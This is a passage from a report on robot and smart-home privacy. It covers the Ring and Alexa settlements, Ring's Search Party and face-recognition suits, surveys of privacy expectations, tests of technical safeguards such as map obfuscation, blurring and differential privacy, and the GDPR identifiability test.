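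In the Alexa case, the government alleged that Amazon stored children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and sometimes kept transcripts and location data after users had asked it to delete them. Amazon used some of this data to improve Alexa. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids’ Privacy Violations*.

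Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The court order, described in the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, requires it to delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent asks to keep them. If people ask Amazon to delete data, it may not use that data to build or improve products. The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine* reports that the company disputed the allegations in both cases and denied breaking the law. Both cases were settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

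The deletion rules keep records from building up, but the settlements' main terms do not stop Amazon from combining data it lawfully holds from different devices.

### Ring's Search Party

Ring introduced Search Party in October 2025 to find lost dogs. When someone reports a missing dog in the Ring app, software scans saved video from nearby outdoor Ring cameras. If it finds a likely match, the camera's owner gets a notification and decides whether to share the clip. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner renews it. The feature is on by default in eligible cameras, according to GeekWire's *What Ring’s Search Party actually does*.

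Search Party attracted little attention until Ring advertised it during the Super Bowl in February 2026. The advertisement showed cameras switching on across a neighbourhood, and many viewers wondered what would stop Ring from looking for a person in the same way. Senator Ed Markey urged Amazon to stop using face recognition in its doorbells and argued that the technology behind Search Party could "just as easily" find people (Markey, 2026). Two weeks later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that camera owners had given only passive consent and needed six steps to turn the feature off. He also pointed out that Ring could search cameras near clinics, schools and courthouses (Krishnamoorthi, 2026).

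Ring responds that Search Party does not use AI to identify people, that a search can cover only the area around the pet owner's home, and that customers control their footage. It also told GeekWire that it keeps Search Party footage out of the service through which police ask owners for video. Asked how Ring balances such features against privacy, its founder, Jamie Siminoff, said, "You don't balance it," explaining that customers have complete control.

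That answer covers the sharing of a clip but not the scan before it, which happens automatically unless the owner has opted out. It also doesn't help pedestrians, who have no settings to change. The feature may not stay limited to dogs. 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs* reports that Siminoff told staff in an email that the feature was "first for finding dogs". In the same email, as Krishnamoorthi quotes it, he wrote of a future in which Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods".

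Markey's "just as easily" probably overstates how easily Search Party could find someone whose face is hidden and who has changed clothes. But Search Party covers a small area for a few hours, which would keep false matches down. It is the closest example in this section to a pooled fleet, because one query can run across many households' cameras. There is no evidence that Ring has used it to look for people.

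Days after the advertisement, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety that would have let police using Flock's software request video from Ring owners. Search Party was unrelated to the partnership (Fortune, 2026), so the cancellation did not address the objection to Search Party.

### Lawsuits over doorbells that recognise faces

Ring's Familiar Faces feature lets cameras recognise people and lets owners name regular visitors. Amazon (2025) defended it to Markey as "responsible innovation" and said face recognition is common in smart security cameras. Markey replied that visitors have no way to consent, that owners can keep face data indefinitely, and that anyone who wants their data deleted must ask each owner separately.

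If every owner keeps a separate list of faces, deleting a face is tedious, but nobody can search all the lists at once for a courier who visits 150 doors a day. A single shared list would make deletion easier, but it would be much more dangerous.

*Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes three proposed class actions by people whom home cameras filmed, one against Amazon over Ring and two against Google over Nest. The plaintiffs allege that the cameras make face profiles of neighbours, delivery workers and passers-by without their consent. Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, reported on a Ring suit in June. *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* (Law360) reports that Virginia residents sued Google in California. The companies have switched the features off in Illinois, which has the strictest consent law,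 and they say the data is protected and stays on the device. If it does stay there, the cameras collect face data without pooling it. No court appears to have decided any of the claims yet.

Ring has also begun to make robots. In November 2026, it announced an indoor camera drone that flies preset paths and launches when an alarm sounds. Guariglia and Budington (2026), in *Amazon Ring’s New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, advise people to think twice before buying one. Ring says Search Party cannot use indoor cameras, so it probably excludes the drone's footage for now.

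### How the cases compare with home robots

| Case | Data | Homes | Purpose | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naperville | Electricity use every 15 minutes | All the city utility's customers | Running the grid | City utility |
| Sacramento | Monthly and hourly electricity use | 650,000 customers | Finding cannabis growers | Public utility, which sent results to police |
| Bates | Water use and voice recordings | One | Investigating a death | Water utility and Amazon |
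| Ring settlement | Video, often from bedrooms | More than 55,000 hacked accounts, and others that staff could view | Home security and training software | Ring |
| Alexa settlement | Voice recordings, transcripts and locations | More than 800,000 child profiles | Voice assistant and training software | Amazon |
| Search Party | Saved outdoor video | Participating homes near a lost dog | Finding dogs | Ring |

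Who could use the data, and for what, mattered more than how detailed it was. Sacramento's hourly readings were less detailed than Naperville's, but deputies came to Nguyen's door because the utility was searching the data on behalf of the police.

Home robots can record in much finer detail than either utility's meters. The DJI Romo vacuums reported every three seconds, 300 times as often as a Naperville meter, and their reports included the room. The Seventh Circuit's warning about shorter intervals would easily apply if a city ran such robots, but private companies usually hold the data, as in the Ring and Alexa cases.

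A robot maker with logs from thousands of homes could run a search like Sacramento's, for instance by listing every household that is active all night. Many of those households would include shift workers or new parents. The confidentiality law that stopped SMUD applies to electricity data, so a vacuum customer in California would need to rely on another law.

Robot makers also have the same reason to keep recordings as Ring and Amazon, which both used customers' data to train software. The FTC's approach may therefore suit robots better than the constitutional cases, at least where a company has misled customers or let too many staff see recordings of their homes. The approach is less clearly useful when several companies each keep their promises and someone later combines their records.

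Bates is the only one of these cases in which anyone combined records about the same home from different companies or utilities. Investigators also had a body, a named suspect and physical evidence from the patio, but prosecutors still could not rule out an innocent explanation.

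## Surveys of what people expect and accept

The Naperville judges' doubt that electricity customers accept constant monitoring was partly a claim about public opinion, which surveys can test. Public opinion matters to the law on robot data because whether police have carried out a search depends on what privacy people reasonably expect. Rules based on consent also assume that people understand what they are agreeing to.

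Tokson tested what people understand about data collection by asking 841 American mobile phone users whether their phone company regularly collected information about their location. Only 26.5% said yes, and 58.5% did not know. Asked how the company did it, 12.7% of those who had said yes gave an answer that could refer to cell towers, or about 3% of everyone surveyed. Nine in ten had neither read their phone company's privacy policy nor skimmed it in detail. Empirical Fourth Amendment Scholars (2017), a group of researchers who supported the defendant in *Carpenter*, cited these figures to the Supreme Court. Tokson's participants were younger and better educated than the general population, but people may have learned more about phone tracking since the survey.

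### A survey test of the mosaic theory

In *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) tested whether the public thinks longer tracking is worse. They surveyed 739 Americans who matched the adult population in gender, race and age. In one set of questions, police used a car's built-in GPS to locate it, or to track it for a day, a week or a month. Respondents said whether each would violate reasonable expectations of privacy.

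A majority of people surveyed objected to tracking however long it lasted. The share who saw a violation ranged only from 54% to 63%, and 19% to 27% saw none. These results differ from Justice Alito's view in *Jones*, which would accept a day of tracking but object to a month. Strahilevitz's 2015 talks on the work were titled "Duration Doesn't Matter", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Lior Jacob Strahilevitz*.

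Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Fischer asked 1,195 people when police should be able to get GPS data from a smartphone. Whether police wanted a single location or up to four weeks of tracking, between 79.3% and 83.4% said never or only with probable cause, the standard of evidence for a warrant.

How researchers framed the question affected people's answers more than the length of tracking did. Chao and colleagues asked 1,200 people about police obtaining seven months of location data from a phone company. When the phone was the respondent's own, 85% said this would violate their expectations, compared with about 60% when it was somebody else's and the question mentioned that police had found evidence of a crime. Strahilevitz and Kugler found no significant difference between asking about "privacy", "expectations of privacy" and "reasonable expectations of privacy", so the exact legal phrase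 seems to matter less than whether people imagine an innocent target.

These results are evidence against the mosaic theory as a description of what the public expects. They fit better with *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court held that even two hours of location data was protected. But they do not show that long records are harmless or reveal no more than short ones. Many respondents may have been judging whether police should track people at all, without considering what a month of data could reveal.

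The surveys also asked mostly about police, and people may feel differently about a company's robots. In the question closest to a search of robot logs, Strahilevitz and Kugler asked about police getting a phone company's stored records of whether someone's phone had been near a particular place on a particular day. 49% of respondents saw a violation, 31% did not and 20% were neutral. That is less opposition than to GPS tracking, though the question also implied less precise data.

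Respondents to the same survey rated cameras in parks and face recognition at sporting events as fairly unintrusive. The results are hard to apply to street robots because one robot filming a park resembles the cameras that people tolerate, but pooled recordings that show where a pedestrian went all day resemble the location tracking that most people reject. Opinion might therefore change when companies combine recordings, even though it hardly changes with the length of tracking.

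### Whether courts should follow polls

Judges have rarely used this research. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) found 23 briefs and 12 judicial opinions up to the end of 2023 that cited at least one of thirteen articles measuring people's privacy expectations. Only one court used the findings to support its ruling. In *Love v. State* (2016), Texas's highest criminal court held that police needed a warrant for the content of text messages, and cited a survey in which over 90% of people wanted strong limits on access to phone messages.

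Justice Gorsuch gave reasons for this reluctance in his *Carpenter* dissent. He asked whether the test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect. If it concerns actual expectations, he thought legislators were better placed than judges to find out what they are. Polls can also conflict with settled law. Research he cited suggests people tolerate more intrusion when police are investigating a serious crime, but the Court has held that a crime's seriousness does not reduce Fourth Amendment protection.

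Another objection is that governments could lower people's expectations and then rely on them. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that it would enter any home without a warrant. People might stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said judges should then ask what privacy they were entitled to.

Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether changes in the law shift people's expectations of privacy. They surveyed Americans before and after *Riley v. California* (2014), a unanimous and widely reported decision that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Expectations of privacy rose slightly just after the ruling, but only among the 40% of respondents who had heard of it. The effect had disappeared a year later and had not returned after two years.

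Other people's opinions may influence privacy expectations more than judges do. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2025) found that people were much more likely to believe in a privacy right when told that a majority believed in it. *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (Rader, 2023), which reports an experiment with 746 people, found that beliefs about what others do and think affected choices about using technology that can infer private information. These findings suggest that people may become more willing to live with robots as their neighbours buy them.

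*Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that repeated small intrusions get people used to surveillance, and that the law then permits more of it because the law follows their expectations. The *Riley* study measured the effect of one ruling over two years, so it does not rule out such an effect from living with a technology for decades. Robots seem likely to cause this gradual change, since each new log or camera adds only a little to what people already accept.

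Surveys are most useful to courts for testing factual assumptions. If a judge says that phone users know they are sharing their location, Tokson's survey is good evidence that many do not. Surveys are a weaker basis for deciding how much protection someone deserves, especially when respondents have not thought about what combined records could reveal.

### What people want from household robots

In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024), people had more privacy concerns about home assistants that could move or handle objects, and movement had the larger effect. The 90 participants read descriptions of twelve assistants, ranging from a stationary device that could only observe to one that could go anywhere and handle objects, and rated their concern about each on a 100-point scale. Everyone rated all twelve, which may have encouraged comparison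 and exaggerated the differences.

Windl and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people worried most about cameras and microphones, and much less about motion or temperature sensors. That makes sense for a single embarrassing recording, but the logs in the household example contained no pictures or speech. People may therefore worry least about the data that contributes most to a mosaic harm. People can also misunderstand cameras. In an interview study by Lee and colleagues, participants assumed that a humanoid's cameras worked like human eyes and could not see behind it.

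Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked 15 households (36 people aged 3 to 67) to design the protections they wanted. In sessions of up to two hours, each household tried out a wheeled robot in a laboratory furnished like a living room, then marked on a plan of its own home where such a robot could go. A researcher openly controlled the robot so that people could try out their ideas. The households also discussed situations the researchers described, such as a woman calling out to a passing robot to remind her to order balloons for a surprise party.

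Almost all the households wanted to limit where or when the robot could operate. They also wanted physical controls, such as an off switch or a camera cover, because many did not trust a device to stop listening when told to. Most participants preferred to keep data on the robot or on a server the manufacturer could not access. That would prevent the usual kind of pooling, although participants worried mainly about the manufacturer, not about several companies combining their records.

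Some of the protections would do less to prevent mosaic harm. Li and colleagues recommend that robots use simple sensors such as motion detectors for routine work, and cameras only when someone activates them. This would reduce the risk of an embarrassing picture, but a motion log can still show which bedroom is in use at noon. Separate user profiles would stop one resident from reading another's messages, but many participants wanted the robot to recognise users by face or voice, so it would have to collect more identifying data.

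People did not necessarily want to use the protections they had designed. Li and colleagues give four reasons but do not report how many people each applied to:

- **Effort and usefulness.** Some people would not own a robot that needed so much supervision. One said of managing its data, "I don't want to be in charge of that," and would let the company have it. Several households reconsidered keeping the robot out of bedrooms and bathrooms when they imagined it cleaning them.
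- **Attachment.** One participant expected to feel bad about turning the robot off. Another would be sad if it could not remember small things.
- **Disagreement.** Members of the same household wanted different rooms closed to the robot, or different limits on how long it kept data.
- **Familiarity.** Most expected their preferences to change with time. One family thought they would start ignoring the robot, and another household accepted voice recognition partly because Alexa seemed to do it already.

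The last of these is a small example of the process *Privacy Nicks* describes. The gap also suggests that a long list of privacy settings could look good in a survey but protect few people in practice. However, nobody took the robot home, so the study shows only what people predicted they would do. The sample was small, three-quarters white and mostly well educated.

### People who did not choose the robot

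About half of the households in Li and colleagues' study wanted to restrict how guests used the robot. They worried mostly that a guest might see the family's data or that they would be blamed for the robot's mistakes. Some were also uncomfortable about recording guests without permission and suggested asking for consent or unplugging the robot. Others proposed a "guest mode", but a robot that scans every face to identify guests collects their data before the mode turns on. These are the hosts' opinions, and guests might want something quite different.

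The study included children, who did not always agree with their parents. Of the eight households with a participant under 18, six discussed parental controls. Parents generally wanted to block young children from using the robot. For older children, they wanted to approve sensitive tasks and review conversations. When one mother suggested sending the robot to check on her children in their rooms, her 11-year-old daughter said she would tell it to turn off. They had not settled who should have the final say. An adult in another household worried that, while he was out, a housemate could secretly use the robot to record people.

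This study excluded cleaners and carers who live elsewhere, because participants had to live together at least two days a week. Unlike guests, these workers could lose work if they refused to be recorded. A family that turned off the robot for friends might leave it on to check on a cleaner, so its willingness to protect guests is weak evidence of how it would treat employees.

Pedestrians have less contact with a robot's owner and usually no chance to object. CPO Magazine's *Consumer Privacy Concerns Vary With Location, Social Circumstances* describes a University of Notre Dame study of digital location tracking, whose respondents did not accept that people have little privacy in public places. Their trust also varied significantly with who received the location data. This suggests a pedestrian might accept a delivery robot filming her to avoid a collision but object to the same video going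 to another company. The evidence is indirect because the study was not about robots.

### How to ask about pooled records

Windl and colleagues asked about one assistant at a time, Li and colleagues asked about one shared robot, and the GPS surveys covered one tracked car or phone. We therefore cannot tell from these studies whether people object more when someone combines records from different robots.

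A better survey would randomly give each person one version of the same story. Using the earlier household example, the versions could be:

| Records | Who can search them |
|---|---|
| One month of the vacuum's log | The vacuum company |
| Three months of the vacuum's log | The vacuum company |
| One month each of vacuum, parcel and taxi logs | Each company can search only its own |
| The same three logs for the same month | One company can search them all together |

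Each person would then say whether the arrangement violated the resident's reasonable expectations of privacy. Comparing answers about one and three months of the vacuum's log would show the effect of duration, and comparing answers about the separate and combined logs would show the effect of pooling, because the robots would have recorded the same things in both cases. The survey would need about 470 people per version, or nearly 1,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference, such as 54% versus 63%, at the usual 5% significance level.

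The researchers should also tell a random half of the participants that the combined logs could suggest the resident was ill. If only those people objected, it would probably be because people dislike the harm but do not foresee it. That would be a serious problem for any rule that relied on customers' consent. Asking the same questions about the carer's privacy would test whether people care as much about someone who never agreed to the terms of the vacuum or the delivery robot.

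## Technical safeguards and how they held up in tests

Technical safeguards could protect even a bystander like the carer, because they limit what a robot records or sends whether or not anyone has consented. Researchers have mostly tested them in simulations or on standard image collections, one robot or one map at a time. These tests show where a safeguard fails more clearly than they show how well it would protect people from a working fleet.

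### Sensing less

If a sensor never captures a detail, nobody can upload it, leak it or demand it later. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of what people want from robots that navigate by camera. People preferred the camera to capture low-resolution images in the first place, and the resolution they chose depended on how close the robot was. Huang and colleagues turned these preferences into an adjustable rule that sets the resolution by distance.

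Low-resolution images can hide the text of a letter or the features of a face, but they still show that somebody is in the bedroom at noon. Replacing the camera with lidar also gives limited protection. In the *MultiGait* experiment, software could recognise people from lidar data.

Limiting what a robot senses can protect privacy, but a robot that senses too little may fail at its job. *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems* (Zhang and Shell, 2018) studies this trade-off with a robot that follows a giant panda. The panda's keepers need to know roughly where it is, but poachers may be reading everything the robot records. The robot's estimate must therefore always narrow the panda's location to a stretch of ground no longer than a tracking limit and no shorter than a privacy limit. Discarding detail after recording it is not enough, because poachers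 who took over the robot could copy the detail first.

In the simplest version, the panda moves along a line. The stretch where it might be grows between readings, and the sensor divides that stretch into parts and reports which part holds the panda. Suppose the stretch must be 10 to 20 metres long after each reading and grows by 15 metres before the next. It will then be 25 to 35 metres long, and a sensor that halves it leaves 12.5 to 17.5 metres. That is within the limits, so the robot can follow the panda indefinitely.

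Now suppose the privacy limit is 19 metres and the stretch grows by 10. It reaches 29 or 30 metres, which is too long, but halving it leaves about 15 metres, which is below the privacy limit. A finer sensor would only make the pieces smaller. Zhang and Shell prove that for some combinations of limits and speed, no sensor can meet the limits.

Their guarantee covers only the data held by one robot. If two companies' robots each narrowed a pedestrian's position to a 12-metre stretch, and the stretches overlapped by two metres, anyone with both records could locate her within those two metres.

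### Processing on the robot

A robot can interpret its camera images on board and send out only what other software needs, such as a map. This prevents the usual form of pooling, in which robots upload recordings to the maker. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) tested how much the data still sent out reveals. They trained attack software on 80 simulated rooms, tuned it on 20 and tested it on another 20. In one test, the software received an altered copy of a map and had to find the room it came from, a task where guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

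| Map the robot sends | Successful navigation | Matched to the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, with true position and scale | 100% | 97% |
| Open floor, without true position or scale | 100% | 53% |
| Connections between places, without distances | 100% | 78% |

The robot navigated equally well with all three maps, so sending the most revealing one had no benefit. But the map without distances was easier to match than the rescaled floor plan, so removing more information did not always improve privacy. In a second set of 120 simulated houses, the rescaled floor plan was the easier of the two to match. An engineer would therefore have to test each format rather than assume that the most abstract one was safest. The altered copies came from the original maps, not from a second robot's visit, so the figures measure how distinctive a map is but not how often two companies could match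 the same home.

In Xu and Ayday's object-fetching tests, the robot sent the region where the object was instead of its name. The attack's score for identifying the kind of object fell from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. An outside planning service could therefore direct a robot to a box of medicine without receiving the object's name. Making the shapes of obstacles less precise was a worse trade-off between privacy and performance. The attack's score for naming objects fell only from 0.704 to 0.556, while the score for detecting collisions fell from 1.000 to 0.950.

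A weak attack can make a safeguard look better than it is. Software that used only a summary of the full-scale floor map scored 0.405 at detecting whether a room held privacy-sensitive objects, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer. With the whole map, it scored 0.928.

According to *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (2026), when driverless cars share processed camera data, a receiving car can recover the type and colour of other vehicles from it, which would help to track them. The paper's proposed defence trains one network to hide visual details while another tries to reconstruct them.

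### Blurring faces

Software can blur faces and number plates in a video before upload. This blocks face matching, which is the easiest way to connect a street recording with a named photograph. Blurring leaves the person's clothes and build in the recording, along with the time and place. In *MultiGait*, software could identify most people from silhouettes that had no faces.

Blurring also has to work in nearly every frame. If the software missed one face in 100 and a robot uploaded 100 frames of a pedestrian, the chance of at least one clear picture would be about 63%, assuming independent errors. Blurring has little effect on navigation if the robot navigates with the original video and blurs only the uploaded copy. It may affect training more, because a blurred face no longer shows whether a pedestrian has noticed the robot.

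### Rotating identifiers and SHARP

A robot or car can regularly change the identifier it attaches to its messages, so that records from different days do not share one. This makes the records harder to link, but only if nothing else in them identifies the robot or car. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy-Aware Sharing of Raw Spatial Sensor Data for Cooperative Perception* that a car's sensor noise, driving style and routes can link its changing identifiers. The car's camera images also reveal where it was. In their tests, existing software worked out the camera's positions in all 183 simulated image sequences, taking less than a tenth of a second per frame.

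SHARP, a framework from December 2025, is designed for cars from different makers that share raw sensor data. A car would build a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, generate the view from a false position nearby and send that instead of the true view. Manufacturers would also agree on a common data format that hides the quirks of each company's sensors, but this part is still a proposal.

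Liu and colleagues tested the false positions in 73 simulated traffic scenes, running each scene 50 times. The receiving car matched each sender to a car in view. When the false positions were 12 metres off, about the width of four lanes, 25% of the matches were wrong. Liu and colleagues call this effective, but a receiver that is right 75% of the time could still follow most of the cars around it.

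The false views did little damage to the receiving car's perception. Its error in judging relative depth was 0.0142 without sharing, 0.0088 with the true view, and between 0.0083 and 0.0127 with false ones.

SHARP protects the car that took the picture, but the false view it creates still shows which junction the car was at. It also leaves pedestrians in their real positions, because a warning that placed them elsewhere would be useless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing raw data could turn cars into a mass surveillance system, and recommend blurring faces and license plates as well.

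### Sharing model updates instead of recordings

In federated learning, each robot trains a copy of a model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them with changes from other robots. This removes one of the main reasons for pooling recordings, but the company still keeps logs to run its service, such as records of delivery times.

An attacker who sees one robot's update can sometimes reconstruct the recordings behind it. The attacker invents some data, calculates the update it would have produced and adjusts the data until the two updates match. For robots that learn by trial and error, many sets of false data also match, including impossible sequences of events. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes a method that rules out many of these by requiring the invented data to fit how the robot's environment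 behaves.

*RoboFL* (2026) proposes a way for institutions to train robots together without exchanging recordings. It acknowledges that the model updates they share instead may leak information, and it offers no formal guarantee. Adding noise to the updates could strengthen protection, as could secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined total.

The trained model can also leak private information. *SoK* describes research by Christie and colleagues on robots tuned to one user. A stranger could learn that user's preferences by running the model and watching what it did. Their remedy is a digital key, and without it the robot behaves as if it had never been tuned.

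The effect of federated learning on performance is less clear. In *FLAME*, Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues (2025) built a test from more than 160,000 simulated demonstrations of robots handling objects. They found that standard federated methods were promising but still had important difficulties.

### Protecting stored maps

Some robots locate themselves by comparing camera images with a map on a company's server, and software can recreate pictures of a room from such a map. One defence replaces each point in the map with a line through it in a random direction. The server can still calculate the camera's position from enough lines, but it no longer stores the points.

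Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in this defence and in every similar one then published (*Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information*). The lines of points that were close together all pass near the same spot, so an attacker can estimate each point's original position by finding the place on its line that is closest to its neighbours' lines. The attacker must first work out which points were neighbours, but a neural network could often guess this from the points' image descriptors, which the server needs for matching.

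The complete attack worked on points from single images. In indoor images 640 pixels wide, using one common type of descriptor, it placed 86% of the points hidden by lines within 25 pixels of their true positions. For three-dimensional maps, Chelani and colleagues supplied the neighbours themselves. Even when half of those neighbours were wrong, the attack placed 68% to 95% of indoor points within 10 centimetres of their true positions, depending on the defence.

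*Revisiting Geometric Obfuscation with Dual Convergent Lines for Privacy-Preserving Image Queries* (Kim, Moon and Hong, 2026) presents a defence against this attack for the images a device sends to a server, not for stored maps. The defence draws each line to one of two fixed points at the top and bottom of the image, so neighbouring lines mostly meet there rather than near the original points. In a simulation with 1,500 points, the attack recovered only eight to within 30 pixels. Given how earlier defences fared, it would be wise to see how this one holds up against attacks designed specifically for it before relying on it.

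Another approach stores the map only as the parameters of a neural network. Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Seeing Through the Weights* that this does not keep the map private, although several researchers had described it as private by design. They gave such networks unrelated photographs and collected the positions the networks returned. Across seven indoor scenes, the recovered shapes scored 82.8 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness at a tolerance of five centimetres. With access to the parameters, the score rose to 94.2. These scores compare the shapes with what each network had learned about the room, not with a separate scan. The researchers have not yet tested a server that returns only the camera's position, which would reveal less.

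*Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) reports that methods for protecting a robot's map typically make locating the robot slower and less accurate, and proposes obscuring the images instead. For a vacuum that cleans one flat, keeping the map on the robot would avoid this loss of speed and accuracy.

### Adding noise to pooled statistics

Differential privacy adds noise to a published count, in an amount set by the privacy parameter ε. If each person can change the count by at most one, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 at ε = 0.1. Noise of that size would barely affect a count of 200 pedestrians an hour on a street, but it would make a count of the people in one house useless. This method therefore suits statistics about crowds and can do little for the log of a single home.

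If a company publishes the same count repeatedly with fresh noise, an observer can average the noise away. This is one reason the values of ε add up across releases. Noise that protects individuals still leaves facts about groups visible. Xie and colleagues treat the protection of such facts as a separate kind of privacy for driverless cars, because combined records can expose a city's infrastructure and sensitive sites.

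Prorok and Kumar (2017), in *A Macroscopic Model for Differential Privacy in Dynamic Robotic Networks*, apply differential privacy to teams of robots. Their method protects each robot's type and its interactions with other robots or users, not the identity or movements of people the robots see. They compare two teams that differ in the type of one robot and calculate the ratio of the probabilities that each team produces a given observation. The logarithm of the largest ratio is the "leakage", which corresponds to ε in differential privacy.

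In one example, three robots share two units of a resource, such as chargers. Type A robots take a free charger at three times the rate of type B robots. An observer can see how many robots are charging but not their types. If one is charging and the observer knows that the two idle robots are an A and a B, there is about a 57% chance that the third is a B. Seeing no robots charging would reveal the most, because that is 1.8 times as likely with one A and two Bs as with two As and one B. The leakage between those two teams is therefore ln 1.8, or about 0.59.

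Prorok and Kumar measure leakage but do not add noise to reduce it. In one of their models, adding robots improved privacy because each robot became harder to single out. Adding robots would probably reduce a pedestrian's privacy, since they would see her more often. To protect her, the calculation would have to compare records that include her with records that do not.

### Three robots and a corridor

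Suppose a vacuum, a delivery robot and a security robot from different companies share a corridor in a block of flats. Each must know whether anyone is there before entering, and the nearest robot tells the other two. It could send video, a lidar point cloud, or a single bit that means "occupied" or "empty" and expires after a minute.

| What the robot shares | What the other companies receive | What they could learn from a month of copies |
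|---|---|---|
| Video | Faces, clothes, parcels and open doors | Who lives there, who visits and what they carry |
| Point cloud | Body shapes, movements and the corridor's layout | Which visits were probably by the same person |
| One bit | Whether anyone is there | When the corridor is in use |

The bit is enough for deciding whether to wait, and the other two options mainly add information the robots don't need for this task. Somebody could step out of a flat a second after the robot sent "empty", so each robot would still need its own sensors to avoid people. It should also treat an expired bit as "unknown" and check again.

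Expiry protects people only if every receiver deletes the bit. At one bit a minute, a year's record would be 525,600 bits, or about 66 kilobytes, so a company could keep it all at almost no cost. The record would reveal little about any one household if the corridor served 20 flats, but if it served only one, the record would show when the residents came and went, much like the vacuum's log in the household example.

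Sending the bit only when a robot asks would work better than adding noise. Three robots that each made ten trips a day would produce 30 answers instead of 1,440, with no continuous record to keep. If the robot instead deliberately gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the others would often wait needlessly or enter when somebody was there, and anyone who kept the bits could still see the daily pattern.

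### When several companies join their records

When companies combine their records, safeguards that remove a name or number are the most vulnerable, because another company may have the missing information. Safeguards that prevent a record from being created hold up better.

| Safeguard | Does it still help after companies join their records? |
|---|---|
| Sensing less | Yes, for details that no company's robots captured |
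| Processing on the robot | Yes for recordings, but not for the logs it sends out |
| Blurring faces | Partly, since clothes, build, time and place remain |
| Rotating identifiers | Very little if an address or a route connects the records |
| Sharing model updates | Yes for recordings, if the updates are protected too |
| Protecting stored maps | Doubtful, given how many defences have failed |
| Adding noise | Yes, but the guarantee weakens with each company's release |
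| One bit that expires | Yes, if every receiver deletes it before the records are joined |

Encryption can let competing companies combine data without showing it to one another. In *Sarus* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026), each company's car summarises the objects it detects, encrypts the summaries and sends them to a server. The server adds the encrypted numbers but cannot read them, and an authorised party decrypts the total. In 8,008 tests with video from a driving track, the combined result was almost identical to the one computed without encryption.

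With this safeguard, each car had to send over 26 megabytes for a scene with 25 objects, instead of less than 10 kilobytes. Preparing the data took about 0.36 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel five metres.

*Sarus* also appears to leave some useful data unencrypted. In the published algorithm, each encrypted summary carries a readable label giving the object's type and its square on a shared grid. A server that kept these labels could log when a pedestrian was in a particular square. Whoever received the decrypted total would also get a pooled picture of the street, so the system protects the companies' secrets better than the pedestrian's privacy.

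In the household example, the delivery and taxi companies need to keep some records of deliveries and rides, at least to settle complaints and charge customers. The vacuum's maker doesn't need the vacuum's log, because the robot can use it to choose an empty room without sending it anywhere. Keeping that log on the vacuum would hide the bedroom's daytime use and remove the hall record that connected the taxi passenger to this house. The other two companies could still combine their records, but these would show only that someone accepted a parcel in mid-morning and that a passenger got out somewhere on the same street.

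## Whether data protection law covers pooled robot data

Data protection law might stop the delivery and taxi companies from combining those records, because it restricts private companies as well as governments. But it usually applies only to data about an identifiable person. If a delivery robot logs that a tall person passed a corner at ten past eight, its owner may be unable to tell who that was, in which case the law may not cover the log. Another company's robot might log a tall person leaving a particular front door five minutes earlier. Anyone with both logs could perhaps work out which resident it was, so the law might cover the pooled records even if it covered neither log alone.

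Data protection law covers much robot data from the start. A vacuum's log is personal data if the maker stores it under a customer's account, and a recognisable video of a pedestrian is personal data too. The gap in coverage matters mainly for sparse records of bystanders and for logs that a company strips of names before passing them on.

### The European test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a company must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, including means that someone else has. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, excludes methods that are impossible, illegal, or take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

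*Breyer* (2016) concerned German government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses. Only a visitor's internet provider knew whose address it was. The court held that the addresses were still personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get a visitor's name, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. A robot company that logs number plates may be in a similar position if it can learn a car owner's name after a collision.

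The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the test in a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation closed on 30 October, and the EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing her from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat her differently, even if nobody knows her name. On a street with many black suits and many dogs, neither a suit nor a dog identifies anyone, but there may be only one person in a black suit walking a dog. The draft also comes very close to describing mosaic harm when it says that someone can be identifiable even if the necessary information is spread across several organisations, provided that somebody is reasonably likely to combine it.

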